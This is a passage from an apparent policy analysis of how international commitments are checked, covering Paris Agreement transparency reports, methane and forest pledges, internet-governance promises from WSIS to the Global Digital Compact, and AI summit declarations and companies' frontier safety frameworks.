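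The Paris Agreement's compliance committee opens a case when a party has not submitted a target or a compulsory report, or has skipped the public stage, but it has no mandate to examine a party's failure to meet its target. The committee describes its approach as "non-adversarial and non-punitive" in UNFCCC's *Annual report of the Paris Agreement Implementation and Compliance Committee* (2025).

Even these procedural duties contain undefined terms. Each new target must be "successive", and committee members disagreed about whether that means it must run to a later year than the last one. Developed countries must submit forecasts of their climate finance every two years, but the agreement does not list the developed countries. Some members wanted to go by what each party calls itself, others by an annex to the 1992 climate convention. The committee opened 208 cases in 2025, according to UNFCCC's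 *Paris Agreement Implementation and Compliance Committee* (2026). That equals the 171 parties without a new target plus the 37 with a missing report, so apparently none of the cases concerned the finance forecasts. For those forecasts, the uncertainty over who must submit them seems to have mattered more than the clear deadline.

The committee can also take up "significant and persistent inconsistencies" in a party's reporting, but only if the party agrees. In July 2026 it was still working out how to define "significant" and "persistent", according to UNFCCC's *Report on the 17th meeting* (2026).

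### How the global stocktake uses them

Every five years the parties add up their collective progress in a global stocktake, which is supposed to inform the next round of national targets. The stocktake is not allowed to single out countries. In the first one, which ended in Dubai in 2023, the parties found that the world was off track and called for tripling renewable energy capacity by 2030, without setting national shares.

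The second global stocktake opened in Antalya on 18 November 2026 and will end in 2028. *Global Stock Take 2 at COP31* (Roychowdhury, 2026) lists the transparency reports among the stocktake's sources. Governments were already divided over other evidence. Developed and least developed countries want the next assessment from the UN's climate science panel included without delay, while some large developing economies oppose a hurried timetable.

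The reports have made the total of countries' figures more reliable, but coverage is incomplete and the data lag. UNFCCC's *2025 Synthesis Report of Biennial Transparency Reports* (2025) summarises the first round, using 101 reports that covered about 75 per cent of global emissions in 2020. Their most recent data were for 2022. Reports filed at the end of 2026 will normally include data up to 2024, so a stocktake that finishes in 2028 will depend heavily on figures four years old.

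### Who filed, and how late

The first reports were due on 31 December 2024. By early April 2025, 37 parties with a duty to report had left out at least one compulsory part. Thirty lacked an inventory, 33 lacked the information on progress, and two developed countries lacked the information on support. Another 11 had filed after the deadline. About 120 parties had the duty at that time, so roughly 72, or 60 per cent, had filed complete reports on time.

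| End of committee meeting | Parties with a duty to report that still lacked something | Poorest countries and small islands that had filed voluntarily |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 37 | 14 |
| July 2025 | 33 | 16 |
| March 2026 | 15 | 26 |
| July 2026 | 14 | 28 |

Pingault and Martius (2025), in *Assessing the first Biennial Transparency Reports submitted to the UNFCCC*, found that all 90 reports still missing in February 2025 were due from countries outside the convention's list of industrialised parties. The reasons late parties gave the committee included too few staff, no working inventory system, changes of government and armed conflict. In some cases the state probably could not yet do what the clause required, which is how the Chayeses explain most non-compliance.

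Parties were even later with their targets, which were due on 10 February 2025. By early April, only 24 of 195 parties had submitted one. Dawn noted that parties face no penalty for being late. By 18 November 2026, the number had reached 167, according to UNFCCC's *Draft text* (2026), a proposed decision for the Antalya summit. The draft also records 140 first transparency reports, 112 expert reviews and 80 parties in the public stage.

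Twelve parties had not answered any of the committee's letters by July 2026. In March, the committee had put off deciding whether to name them. It disagreed about this again in July and moved the question to September. The UN's public registries already show which parties have filed, so the committee was hesitating to repeat public information in its own name.

The second reports are due on 31 December 2026. The UNFCCC announced the first submission in *Colombia becomes first country to submit its second Biennial Transparency Report*. In mid-November, more than 50 parties had still not submitted a first report, whether required or voluntary, and those that filed one late have had little time to prepare another. The public stage is also falling behind schedule. Even if 37 parties attended every half-yearly session, the first round would last until about mid-2028, but the second is supposed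 to begin at the end of 2027.

### Global totals for methane and forests

Two promises made alongside the official talks in Glasgow in 2021 include no country-by-country reporting. Under the Global Methane Pledge, which the United States and the EU launched, more than 150 countries have agreed to work together to cut human-caused methane emissions worldwide by at least 30 per cent from 2020 levels by 2030. In the Glasgow declaration on forests, more than 140 leaders promised to work collectively to "halt and reverse forest loss and land degradation by 2030".

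The methane pledge sets an amount, a baseline and a deadline, and total emissions can be measured. The UN Environment Programme and a partner coalition reported in November 2025 that, under existing laws, emissions in 2030 would be about 5 per cent above the 2020 level. If governments carried out all the plans they had already submitted, emissions would be about 8 per cent below that level. So an outsider could say, five years ahead, that the world was likely to miss the target.

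Outsiders could not tell which participants were missing the pledge's target, because it covers the whole world's emissions and sets no targets for individual countries. Even a participant whose emissions doubled would not have missed a target of its own. The world total includes emissions from China, India and Russia, which have not joined, and participants account for about half of it. If emissions elsewhere stayed level, the participants would have to cut their own by 60 per cent to reduce the world total by 30 per cent. If emissions elsewhere rose, the participants could cut deeply and the world could still miss the target.

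Satellites can now detect large methane leaks at individual oil and gas sites, and the UN Environment Programme alerts the governments and companies responsible. According to its figures for 2025, about 12 per cent of alerts got a response, up from 1 per cent a year earlier. The satellite evidence is detailed, independent and specific to a site, which makes it better than most of what the Paris system collects. But better measurement does not make national commitments verifiable here, because their wording creates no national duty to compare the evidence with.

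The forest declaration is weaker because it also does not define its goal. "Halt and reverse forest loss" could mean that no natural forest is cleared, or that new planting makes up for clearing. Days after signing, Indonesian ministers said that the promise did not mean zero deforestation by 2030. Nobody could prove them wrong because the text does not specify which meaning applies.

Several bodies measure forests anyway. The Forest Declaration Assessment, a yearly review by research and campaign groups, uses the strict reading and draws a straight line from recent losses to zero in 2030. It found that the world lost 8.1 million hectares of forest in 2024, 63 per cent more than that path allowed. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, which compiles its statistics largely from national reports, found in 2025 that deforestation had slowed over several decades. Both findings can be true,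 and a government can quote whichever suits it because the declaration has no official path and no official body to measure progress.

The separate national reports could make these promises partly verifiable. Every inventory with full coverage includes methane and has a section on land use. A tracker can therefore compare each participant's methane emissions with their 2020 level, without any change to the pledge, and report whether they have risen. To judge whether a country had done enough, the tracker would still have to make up that country's share of the collective target, much as the Toronto analysts supply thresholds for vague G7 promises.

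### Have the reports changed anything besides the paperwork?

Filing seems to respond to pressure. Between October 2025 and March 2026, after the committee had written to late parties, parties submitted 75 new targets and 13 overdue compulsory reports. The secretariat credits the committee's work, but the letters may have played only a small part, because the Belém climate summit took place in the same months and governments dislike arriving at a summit without a target.

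*The Quiet Success of the Paris Agreement Enhanced Transparency Framework*, an October 2026 brief from the Center for Global Sustainability, treats the 138 reports filed by then as a sign that very different governments take their duties seriously. It found the expert reviews constructive, but it also found that governments and civil society had paid far less attention to the public stage than the system's designers expected. This is a serious weakness because the system has no penalties and relies on others noticing when governments fall short.

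*G20 Countries Have Submitted Climate Progress Reports for the First Time* (Elliott 2026) uses the reports to examine whether the largest economies were on course for their own targets. Outsiders made such estimates before the Paris Agreement, but they had to piece together data in different formats. Pingault and Martius devised a way to score how transparent the reports are. PATPA, a partnership that helps governments prepare the reports, calls the information "vital for shaping more ambitious, evidence-based" targets. Ministries may plan better once they have an inventory, but PATPA exists to promote reporting, and this is its own assessment.

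Research on companies suggests that publishing emissions can sometimes reduce them. Britain made listed companies disclose theirs from 2013, and Benedikt Downar and colleagues found that the companies' plants cut emissions by about 8 per cent compared with similar plants elsewhere in Europe. Countries, however, have no investors who might sell in response. Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr estimated that Kyoto's numerical targets lowered domestic emissions in the countries that accepted them by about 7 per cent, but the emissions embodied in those countries' consumption hardly changed because imports grew. Kyoto counted emissions where they occurred, so a country could meet its target by importing steel instead of making it.

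No comparable estimate is available for the Paris reports, and one would be hard to make because nearly every country took on the duty at once. The only parties free to decide when to file are the poorest countries and small islands, which differ too much from the rest to serve as a comparison group. The unadopted Antalya draft credited the agreement with progress, citing a fall in projected warming from more than 4°C to about 2.6°C if governments fully implement their plans. Cheaper solar panels and batteries explain part of that fall. Three UN reports in October 2026 found progress towards the national targets "substantially insufficient", according to Sustainability Online's *Progress on climate policy 'substantially insufficient'* (2026).

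That last finding comes from the reporting system, which was built to reveal a shortfall and has done so. There is little evidence so far that governments act on what the reports show. But there has been only one round of reports, most of them less than two years old, so it is too early to conclude that governments won't act.

### The last two summits and the American withdrawal

The Belém summit of November 2025 adopted a set of global indicators for adaptation, according to C2ES (2026), an American climate policy institute. Adaptation had lacked agreed measures, so this added something to check, but the parties specified that the indicators were voluntary and not a basis for comparing countries. The summit produced less to check on fossil fuels and deforestation, where scores of countries wanted plans in the formal decision but settled for "roadmaps" that the Brazilian presidency would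 develop outside the UN process, according to Carbon Brief's *COP30*.

In Antalya a year later, at least 32 countries rejected the proposed pact in the closing session, Carbon Brief reported. This did not change the reporting duties, which rest on the treaty and the Katowice rules, so reports are still due at the end of December. The pact would only have invited parties to file on time. Between the drafts of 16 and 19 November, it lost a passage on the need for predictable support to help developing countries prepare their reports. That passage might have done more than the invitation to get reports filed on time.

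The parties also failed to agree on further guidance about the features of national targets. This failure was less noticed but matters more for checking targets, because the guidance might have made them easier to compare. The item passes automatically to the next session, according to *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (Chatterjee and Kung, 2026), an advocacy group's account that blames the EU for the collapse. Outside the negotiations, about 80 countries signed up to the goal of a 35 per cent share for electricity by 2035.

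The United States filed its first transparency report and a new target under the Paris Agreement in December 2024, in the last weeks of the Biden administration. It then missed the deadline for the yearly inventory that the 1992 convention requires. It left the Paris Agreement on 27 January 2026, and the Trump administration announced the same month that the country would leave the convention too.

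The American withdrawal took the second-largest emitter, with more than a tenth of the world's emissions, out of the reporting system. It led to no case before the compliance committee, because a state that has left owes no report, and the filing rate among the remaining parties did not fall. Outsiders can still estimate American emissions from fuel statistics and satellite data, but they have lost the official inventory and the chance to question American officials about it. The American target also stayed on the UN registry after the duty to pursue it ended. In July 2026 the committee complained that the registry still labelled as "active" the targets of countries that were no longer parties, and asked the secretariat to look into it.

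## Deadlines and appointed measurers in internet governance

The Paris Agreement's compliance committee can pursue a government that misses a deadline because the treaty fixes what each party must send and by when, and the committee is responsible for noticing gaps. In internet governance, the making of shared rules for how the internet runs and develops, governments have usually agreed on only some of these elements. Many of their promises come from the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), a UN conference that met in Geneva in December 2003 and in Tunis in November 2005. According to ITU, leaders and ministers from 176 countries came to Geneva to endorse a declaration and a plan.

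### Ten targets and no measurer

In WSIS's *Plan of Action* (2003), governments agreed on ten "indicative targets" for 2015. Most were to connect places such as villages, schools, libraries and hospitals with information and communication technologies, from radios to the internet. Governments "may" take the targets into account when they set national ones, "considering the different national circumstances", so a government that ignored all ten would not have broken any commitment.

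Only one target contained a number, calling for "more than half the world's inhabitants" to have ICTs within their reach. Four others covered "all" of something, such as all government departments. The rest gave no share, so under a literal reading a country could have met the first target by connecting two villages.

When governments agreed on the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS) targets in 2003, they gave nobody the job of checking progress. In 2008 the UN's Economic and Social Council recommended that the Partnership on Measuring ICT for Development, a group of international organisations that compile digital statistics, track the targets, according to ICTlogy's *Measuring the WSIS Targets*. ITU, a member of the Partnership, published the first global assessment in 2010. The Partnership did not produce its list of 52 indicators until 2011. It sent governments a questionnaire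 in 2013 and published its final review in June 2014.

The Millennium Development Goals, the UN's targets on poverty, health and education, had the same 2015 deadline. The General Assembly asked for regular progress reports on them from the start, and a group of agencies and statisticians met from 2002 to prepare the data. ITU's *Conclusions and way forward* (2014), the last chapter of the final review, draws this contrast. The comparison is not quite fair, because many governments already collected figures on poverty and child deaths, while few had any on connected museums. Still, in both cases systematic counting began only after a UN body had asked for it. The deadline mainly determined when the last report would be due. Studies of G7 and G20 promises disagree on whether deadlines also make governments try harder.

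### What the final review could measure

| Target | What the review found | What it could not establish |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Villages | Mobile coverage on course to reach all rural communities by 2015, internet access far behind | Household access in most of the poorest countries |
| 2. Schools | Nearly all online in rich countries, a wide range elsewhere | Use of radio and television in most countries' schools |
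| 3. Research centres | Typically all on broadband, where data existed | The position in countries without data |
| 4. Libraries, museums, post offices, archives | All or nearly all public libraries on broadband in almost half of 30 countries | The position in most of the world |
| 5. Hospitals and health centres | At least three-quarters of hospitals connected in almost 80% of responding countries | Use of computers for patient records |
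| 6. Government departments | A central government website in every country | How many officials used computers, in most countries |
| 7. School curricula | Under 10% of teachers trained to teach basic computer skills in most countries | Whether curricula had changed, since the indicators cover training and teaching methods |
| 8. Radio and television | A television in about 80% of households, but 35% in the least developed countries | Radio access in some developing countries |
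| 9. Languages online | English down from 46% to 15% of Wikipedia articles between 2003 and 2013 | The languages of internet users and of web pages |
| 10. Half the world's people | Almost one mobile subscription per person, almost 40% of people online | Whether the world had met the target |

Only the last target had a number, but the plan did not specify which technology counted. The world had met the target if mobile phones counted, but not if it was measured by internet use. ITU expected internet use to get close to 50 per cent by the end of 2014 if it kept growing by 3 per cent a year. Even if that meant three percentage points a year, internet use would have reached only about 43 per cent.

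The assessors also had to finish defining the targets. Governments had promised "to connect villages", but the assessors measured progress towards connecting all villages, and did the same for schools, libraries and hospitals. They narrowed other targets. For example, the plan covered both local and central government departments, but the review's version of that target mentions only central ones. The Toronto analysts define G7 promises in much the same way, although the Partnership at least had a UN council's recommendation behind it.

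ITU concluded that the targets were so vague that it was hard to find indicators for them. That is probably true of the target on languages, but vagueness explains much less about the one on libraries. The term "public library" is clear, and whether a library has broadband is a simple question, yet only 30 countries answered it. According to ITU, governments had not involved statisticians in choosing the targets, and national data were scarce on anything that no international agency already collected. The biodiversity target on food waste had a similar problem.

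Most of the figures came from governments, and ITU warned that better-connected countries were more likely to reply, which may have inflated the results. A few indicators did not depend on ministries. Anyone can check whether a country has a government website. The World Health Organization also runs HINARI, which gives health institutions in developing countries online access to scientific journals, so only institutions with an internet connection can use it. The number of institutions using it rose from 792 in 2003 to 5,584 in 2013. This is only a minimum count of connected institutions, since a connected hospital may never register, but it is closer to verification than a ministry's answer to a questionnaire.

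### "Enhanced cooperation"

The hardest dispute at the summit was over who should control the internet's central functions. ICANN, a California non-profit that coordinates domain names, worked under a contract with the US government. Many governments wanted an equal say, but the United States refused to hand over its role. Just before the Tunis meeting opened, negotiators settled on the phrase "enhanced cooperation". In WSIS's *Agenda for the Information Society* (2005), usually called the Tunis Agenda, governments recognised the need for such cooperation so that they could carry out their responsibilities in international internet policy "on an equal footing", though not in day-to-day technical matters. They did not describe what anyone would do differently.

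The commitment was fairly specific except about the action it required. The UN Secretary-General was to start the process in the first quarter of 2006, and the organisations involved were to provide annual performance reports.

The next paragraph of the Tunis Agenda asks the Secretary-General to convene a new discussion body, the Internet Governance Forum, by the second quarter of 2006. The Forum first met in Athens on 30 October 2006, so everyone could see that it was four months late. Nobody could establish whether enhanced cooperation was late, although the same governments had given the same official a similar deadline in the same text. Besides the difference in wording, the Tunis Agenda gives the Forum no oversight function and makes it non-binding, which is why governments that disagreed about control could agree on a meeting.

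The reports did not settle what the phrase meant. When the UN secretariat asked for them in 2008, organisations including ICANN mostly described the cooperation they already had. Without a definition, almost any joint activity could count. India and some other developing countries replied that the process had never begun, and in 2011 India proposed a UN committee of 50 governments to take charge of internet policy. There was also disagreement over whether the Forum itself counted. A briefing by ITU (2013) described the Forum and the process as "generally" recognised to be distinct.

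A UN working group tried to settle the matter in 2013 and 2014 and failed. In 2015 the General Assembly noted the "divergent views" of governments and asked for a second group. According to the UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development's *Report of the Chair of the Working Group on Enhanced Cooperation* (2018), the second group had 22 government members and 20 from companies, civil society, technical bodies and international organisations. It first asked what the "high level characteristics" of enhanced cooperation were, more than ten years after governments had promised it. After 37 written contributions and five meetings, members could not agree on whether a new institution was necessary. In January 2018 they gave up on recommendations because they still differed over the nature, objectives and scope of the process. Hill (2018), writing for Intellectual Property Watch, traced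 the problem to the Tunis Agenda, which contained no clear agreement on how to carry out enhanced cooperation.

The second group first met on 30 September 2016, the last day of the US government's contract with ICANN. The end of American oversight removed the main grievance behind the phrase. The Tunis Agenda supports two reasonable views of this change. One is that it was the biggest step towards equal footing since 2005. The other is that it was irrelevant, because control passed to a private organisation with a global membership and governments only advise it.

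Governments have never withdrawn the commitment. They reaffirmed it in the UN General Assembly's *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2025), the result of the summit's 20-year review. That document mentions the second group's work but not that the group produced no recommendations.

### Eleven norms for states in cyberspace

The UN's norms of responsible state behaviour in cyberspace are better defined than enhanced cooperation but have no numerical targets, deadlines or official measurer. Experts from 20 countries, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed on 11 voluntary norms in 2015. In December that year the General Assembly, without a vote, called on all states to be guided by them. A working group open to every member state reaffirmed them in 2021.

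Some of the norms are prohibitions. For example, states should not damage other countries' critical infrastructure or harm the computer emergency teams that respond to attacks. A prohibition needs no amount or deadline, because the permitted number of attacks is zero and the duty starts at once. Other norms ask for positive steps, such as protecting a country's own infrastructure, answering requests for help and encouraging people to report software flaws. These norms do not specify how much protection or encouragement is enough.

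On 23 December 2015, the day the General Assembly adopted its resolution, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in western Ukraine. The damage was obvious within minutes. Ukraine blamed Russia at once, but American prosecutors did not charge Russian military intelligence officers over this and other attacks until October 2020, and Russia denies responsibility. The norm also covers only activity "contrary to" a state's obligations under international law, so a critic has to establish who carried out an attack and then show that it breached those obligations. Better drafting could have removed the need for the legal argument, but it would not have made the attackers easier to identify.

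Later attempts at measurement have concentrated on the positive steps. The 2021 working group encouraged governments to complete a model survey on how they were carrying out the norms, which the UN's disarmament research institute put online. In 2024 its successor attached a voluntary checklist of practical actions to its yearly report. These can show whether a country has an emergency response team or a law on critical infrastructure, and they help governments decide where to begin. But both rely on self-reporting, and a government is unlikely to report attacking a neighbour's power grid, so evidence on the prohibitions still comes from victims, security companies and foreign intelligence agencies.

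### Counting internet shutdowns

Finding out who switched off a country's internet is much easier. Governments usually do it by ordering telephone companies to cut the service, and computers elsewhere can then no longer reach networks inside the country. Several research projects monitor this continuously. Access Now, a digital rights organisation, coordinates a coalition that combines such data with news reports and local groups' accounts to produce a yearly count. It recorded 75 shutdowns in 2016 and 296, in 54 countries, in 2024. Some of the increase probably reflects better detection. The totals also depend on the counting rules, since a few hours without mobile data in one district and a national blackout lasting months may each count as one shutdown.

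These counts began years before the Declaration for the Future of the Internet, which the United States, the EU and about 60 partners launched in April 2022. Its signatories promise, among other things, to refrain from government-imposed shutdowns, total or partial. The declaration is not legally binding and has no reporting duty, reviewer or penalty. But outsiders were already recording shutdowns, with evidence that governments do not control, so the declaration did not need to appoint anyone to do it.

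Senegal signed the declaration. Its government suspended mobile internet in June 2023, during protests over the conviction of an opposition leader, and again in February 2024, after the president postponed an election. The communications ministry announced the suspensions itself, arguing that they would stop the spread of hateful messages. An outsider could therefore conclude that Senegal had broken its promise, but the declaration gave nobody the authority to say so officially. In 2025 the court of the West African regional bloc ruled that the 2023 shutdowns were unlawful under human rights law.

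India, Myanmar and Pakistan, which had the most shutdowns in Access Now's count for 2024, are not signatories. Comparing signatories with non-signatories would therefore make the declaration look effective, but the difference would mostly reflect which countries had been willing to sign.

### Numbers that fell out of the Global Digital Compact

The Global Digital Compact is the UN's broadest agreement on digital policy. The General Assembly adopted it without a vote in September 2024, as an annex to its Pact for the Future. The first draft, released in April and reproduced in Digital Watch's *Global Digital Compact*, contained many numbers.

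| Subject | First draft, April 2024 | Adopted text, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Broadband price | Under 2% of the average income of the poorest 40% | Accessible to "the widest section of the population" |
| Internet speed | At least 10 megabits per second for everyone | No minimum |
| Digital skills | 80% of adults with basic skills, 60% with higher ones | As many people as possible |
| Money for development data | Up 50% | No percentage |
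| Data for tracking the UN's development goals | Up 50% | Up 50% |
| Schools | All online by 2030 | All online by 2030, with hospitals added |
| Connectivity indicators | "Agree" common ones | "Develop and strengthen" them |
| National reports | Voluntary, every year, through a public portal | None |
| High-level review | Every two years, from the Assembly's 2025–26 session | One, in 2027 |

The Internet Society's *Global Digital Compact — Rev.2 Matrix* (2024) shows that the price target was still in the second revision as of 1 July, less than three months before adoption. The review date moved in stages, and AUDRi, a campaign for digital rights, noted that an intermediate draft postponed it by a year.

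The draft price target would have been demanding. Suppose the average income in a country is US$250 a month, but only US$100 among the poorest 40 per cent. A basic connection costing US$4 would take 1.6 per cent of the average income but 4 per cent of the poorer group's, so the price would have to fall below US$2 to meet the target. Private companies set most broadband prices, and some governments probably hesitated to make promises about them. The published drafts do not show which governments objected.

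Even though the number was removed, ITU still publishes the cost of basic broadband as a share of average national income every year, and the Broadband Commission, a body set up by ITU and UNESCO, has its own 2 per cent target. Analysts can therefore still identify the countries that exceed 2 per cent, but they can no longer say that those countries' governments have fallen short of the Compact, because a government can claim that almost any price is within reach of the "widest section" of its population.

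The target for schools kept its deadline and became more precise than the one set in Geneva in 2003. A school could count as connected under the Geneva target if it had a radio, but the Compact specifies the internet. The Compact also refers to Giga, an ITU and UNICEF project that maps schools and their connections and was already collecting data before governments made the promise. Governments had already missed the 2015 deadline for schools, and the Compact does not set out what happens if they miss this one.

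### The 20-year review and its appointed measurers

Some of the Compact's looser wording carried over into the next negotiation. The United Nations' *WSIS+20 Zero Draft* (2025), an early text of the 2025 review, repeated the promise of broadband costs "accessible to the widest section of the population". In the outcome that the General Assembly adopted by consensus on 17 December 2025, the phrase became "accessible and affordable", again with no figure. The pledge on internet shutdowns got weaker. Governments commit in the Compact to refrain from shutdowns, but in the 2025 text they only "stress the importance" of promoting open access to the internet by refraining from them. India was among the countries that let both texts pass.

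Unlike the Geneva plan, the 2025 outcome assigns measurement to named bodies.

| Task | Who must do it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Connect every school to the internet | Governments, collectively | 2030 |
| Review existing indicators and methods | The Partnership on Measuring ICT for Development | 2027 |
| Draw up road maps, including "potential targets, indicators and metrics" | The UN bodies responsible for each area of the Geneva plan | 2027 |
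| Recommend ways to strengthen finance for developing countries | A task force convened by ITU, "within existing resources" | 2027 |
| Report on progress | The UN Secretary-General | Every two years |
| Review the Compact | The General Assembly | 2027 |
| Hold the next full review of WSIS | The General Assembly | 2035 |

Outsiders will be able to check all of these, but only the one on schools requires governments to change anything outside the UN. The others are tasks for UN bodies, such as the annual report of the UN's AI panel. No government has to submit a national report, so the measurers will again depend on whatever data countries choose to collect and share. The UN General Assembly acknowledged "serious gaps" in development data and asked donors for more money for national statistics, but did not name a sum.

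The text does give many current figures. In 2025, 74 per cent of the world's population used the internet. The share was 94 per cent in high-income countries and 23 per cent in low-income ones. Governments could have turned any of these figures into a target by adding a level to reach and a deadline. Instead, the Partnership will review indicators for promises that mostly lack amounts. For broadband, it can report prices without judging whether the promise has been met, or it can choose a threshold itself, as it did for the villages in 2014.

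## International AI declarations from 2023 to 2026 compared

The governments that reviewed the internet summits in 2025 assigned named bodies to measure progress. Governments that sign AI declarations have rarely done so, and outsiders have carried out most of the checking on their own initiative.

Most of the governments' AI texts come from a series of summits that Britain began at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where 28 countries and the EU signed the Bletchley Declaration, according to Total Telecom's *UK puts AI safety in the spotlight at the AI Seoul Summit*. In Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the EU signed a leaders' declaration, and 27 countries and the EU signed a ministerial statement a day later, according to the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). At the Paris summit in February 2025, 58 countries signed, according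 to The Brussels Times' *58 countries, excluding the United States, agree on open, ethical AI* (2025). HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* reports a slightly higher total, probably because it includes bodies such as the African Union Commission. New Delhi hosted the next summit in February 2026.

Outside the summit series, a group of leaders called in September 2026 for tighter control of frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose AI systems. The version published by the President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), lists leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission. Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026), published a day later, gives the total as 21 countries.

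| Text | Endorsers, with date of count | Numbers and dates | Reporting duty | Named judge | Measured since |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU, November 2023 | Another meeting in 2024 | None | None | The meeting took place |
| Seoul Declaration | 10 countries and the EU, May 2024 | None | None | None | Little to score |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | 27 countries and the EU, May 2024 | Proposals for shared risk thresholds by February 2025 | None | None | No shared thresholds by November 2026 |
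| Paris statement | 58 countries, February 2025 | None for individual governments | None | None | Only whether the new bodies exist |
| New Delhi Declaration | 88 endorsers, February 2026; up to 91 in later lists | None | None | None | Little to score |
| Call for Control | 20 countries and the European Commission, 21 September 2026 | None | None | None | Too recent |
| Council of Europe convention | 9 states and the EU, September 2024 (first day) | First report within two years of joining | Yes, for every party | A conference of the parties receives the reports | No report due before late 2027 |
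| Seoul company commitments | 16 companies, May 2024; 20 by February 2025 | One safety framework each by February 2025 | Publication | None | Who published, and how good the frameworks are |
| Hiroshima reporting framework | 20 organisations, April 2025 | One report a year | Yes, to the OECD | None | Who reported |
| Paris Call | 6 states, 10 companies and 4 civil-society groups, 9 November 2026 | None | Publication of test findings, with no date | None | Too recent |

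### Little to score in the governments' texts

The Bletchley endorsers, who included China, set out to build their own risk-based policies, working together "as appropriate" and recognising that national circumstances might lead them to different approaches. The ten countries behind the Seoul Declaration were all American allies or close partners, yet their commitments were not much firmer, so the range of governments at Bletchley may not explain its soft wording. The Seoul countries "support" their own existing efforts to create or expand AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models, which means a government that already had an institute could keep this promise by leaving it open.

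The size of the Paris summit made consensus much harder to reach, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*. The French hosts invited more than 1,000 people from over 100 countries, while the British had capped attendance at their summit at 100 people from 30 countries. The most concrete results in Paris were new bodies, such as an observatory on AI's energy use that the International Energy Agency would run. As with the UN's AI panel, the task that outsiders could check was given to an organisation rather than to the governments that signed. Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, called the summit's ambiguous pledges "a step backwards", according to Deccan Herald's *Paris summit's AI pinky promises aren't enough*. He wanted governments to require companies to test the safety of new systems before releasing them and to share the results.

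Leaders asked for something close to that in the Call for Control, but the text contains hardly any commitments. They call on companies to develop safety protocols that include "mandatory pre-deployment testing", on governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents, and on UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards and enable verification. Only governments can make testing mandatory, and none of the signatories promised to pass such a law. The United States and China, where most of the leading developers are, did not sign the Call, and neither did Britain, France, Japan or India.

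### A treaty with its first reports still to come

The Council of Europe's AI convention is the only binding text in the table and has the clearest reporting clause for governments. Within two years of joining, and periodically after that, each party must report to a conference of all the parties on how it has applied the convention to public bodies and private companies. Outsiders therefore know who must report, to whom and by when. The duties themselves are less specific, since most require parties to adopt or maintain "appropriate" measures. The conference can discuss problems and make recommendations, but it cannot penalise anyone, and no expert teams review the reports as they do for climate reports.

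Its treatment of companies was a useful compromise. During the negotiations, the United States pressed for a text that covered only public bodies, while the EU wanted to include companies. The negotiators settled on requiring each party to submit a declaration about companies when it joins, which weakened the duty but kept it checkable.

Nine states and the EU signed the convention on the first day, 5 September 2024. It takes effect about three months after five signatories, including three Council of Europe members, have ratified it. It did not meet that requirement in its first year, so the first reports cannot fall due before late 2027. Declarations are quicker, which is part of their appeal to summit hosts.

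### Three promises due at the same summit

Three promises made in Seoul were due by the Paris summit of 10 and 11 February 2025. The UK government said the next edition of a scientific report on AI risks would come out in time for the summit. Companies had promised to publish safety frameworks. The governments behind the ministerial statement aimed to propose shared risk thresholds, the points at which a model's abilities would pose "severe risks", according to Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*. One example of such a risk was helping someone acquire chemical weapons.

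The experts published in January 2025. Most of the companies published too. The governments did not agree on any thresholds in Paris, and 21 months later the Paris Call still had "no shared risk limits" (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*).

All three had the same deadline, so it can't explain the difference. One likely explanation is the number of parties that had to agree. A single company can write its own framework, and a chair can settle disputes among experts, but shared thresholds required agreement among 27 governments and the EU's institutions. The thresholds were also the hardest of the three tasks and would have constrained companies in the governments' own countries, so the wording is only partly to blame.

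The host also mattered. According to CSIS, the French government wanted to project optimism about AI more than concern about its risks. When a deadline is tied to the next summit, that summit's host decides whether it is on the agenda. Companies could publish regardless of the agenda in Paris, which is probably one reason their deadline held after the host changed.

Around the earlier Bletchley summit, four major developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. In April 2024, Politico reported that three of them had yet to give Britain's AI safety institute the agreed access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024). The companies were not late, because the agreement had no deadline.

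### Who met the Seoul deadline

According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*, the first 16 companies to join included American firms such as Amazon, Google and OpenAI, as well as Mistral AI from France, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, and Zhipu from China. Magic, MiniMax, Nvidia and 01.AI joined later, bringing the total to 20.

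No official body had the job of checking the Seoul commitments. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, tracked and compared the documents companies published. The March 2025 edition of its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* covered Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. All twelve had signed the Seoul commitments, so 60 per cent of the signatories had a safety framework about a month after the deadline. Ten of the original 16 signatories had one.

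Eight signatories were missing from the list: IBM, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu and 01.AI. A strict assessor could have counted nine, because xAI had published only a draft. Either count is defensible because the clause calls for "a safety framework" without defining one.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already published frameworks before the Seoul summit, so their compliance doesn't show whether the deadline had any effect. Amazon, G42, Meta, Microsoft and xAI all published theirs in roughly the two weeks before the Paris summit ended. The deadline seems at least to have moved publication forward, although some of these companies might have written a framework later in any case.

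A similar share of parties filed complete climate transparency reports on time, and most of the late ones caught up while the compliance committee was writing to them. When the risk-management organisation SaferAI assessed the Seoul frameworks in December 2025, there were still twelve companies to assess. The other eight had no treaty obligations and no committee writing to them. Some of them, including Inflection AI, had also stopped competing to build the most advanced models, so the missing frameworks may matter less than it seems.

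### How good the frameworks were

METR mostly described the frameworks and did not grade them. It identified nine recurring elements, not all of which appear in every framework. They include the capability levels that trigger extra safeguards, protection against model theft, the conditions for halting deployment or development, and how often the company tests.

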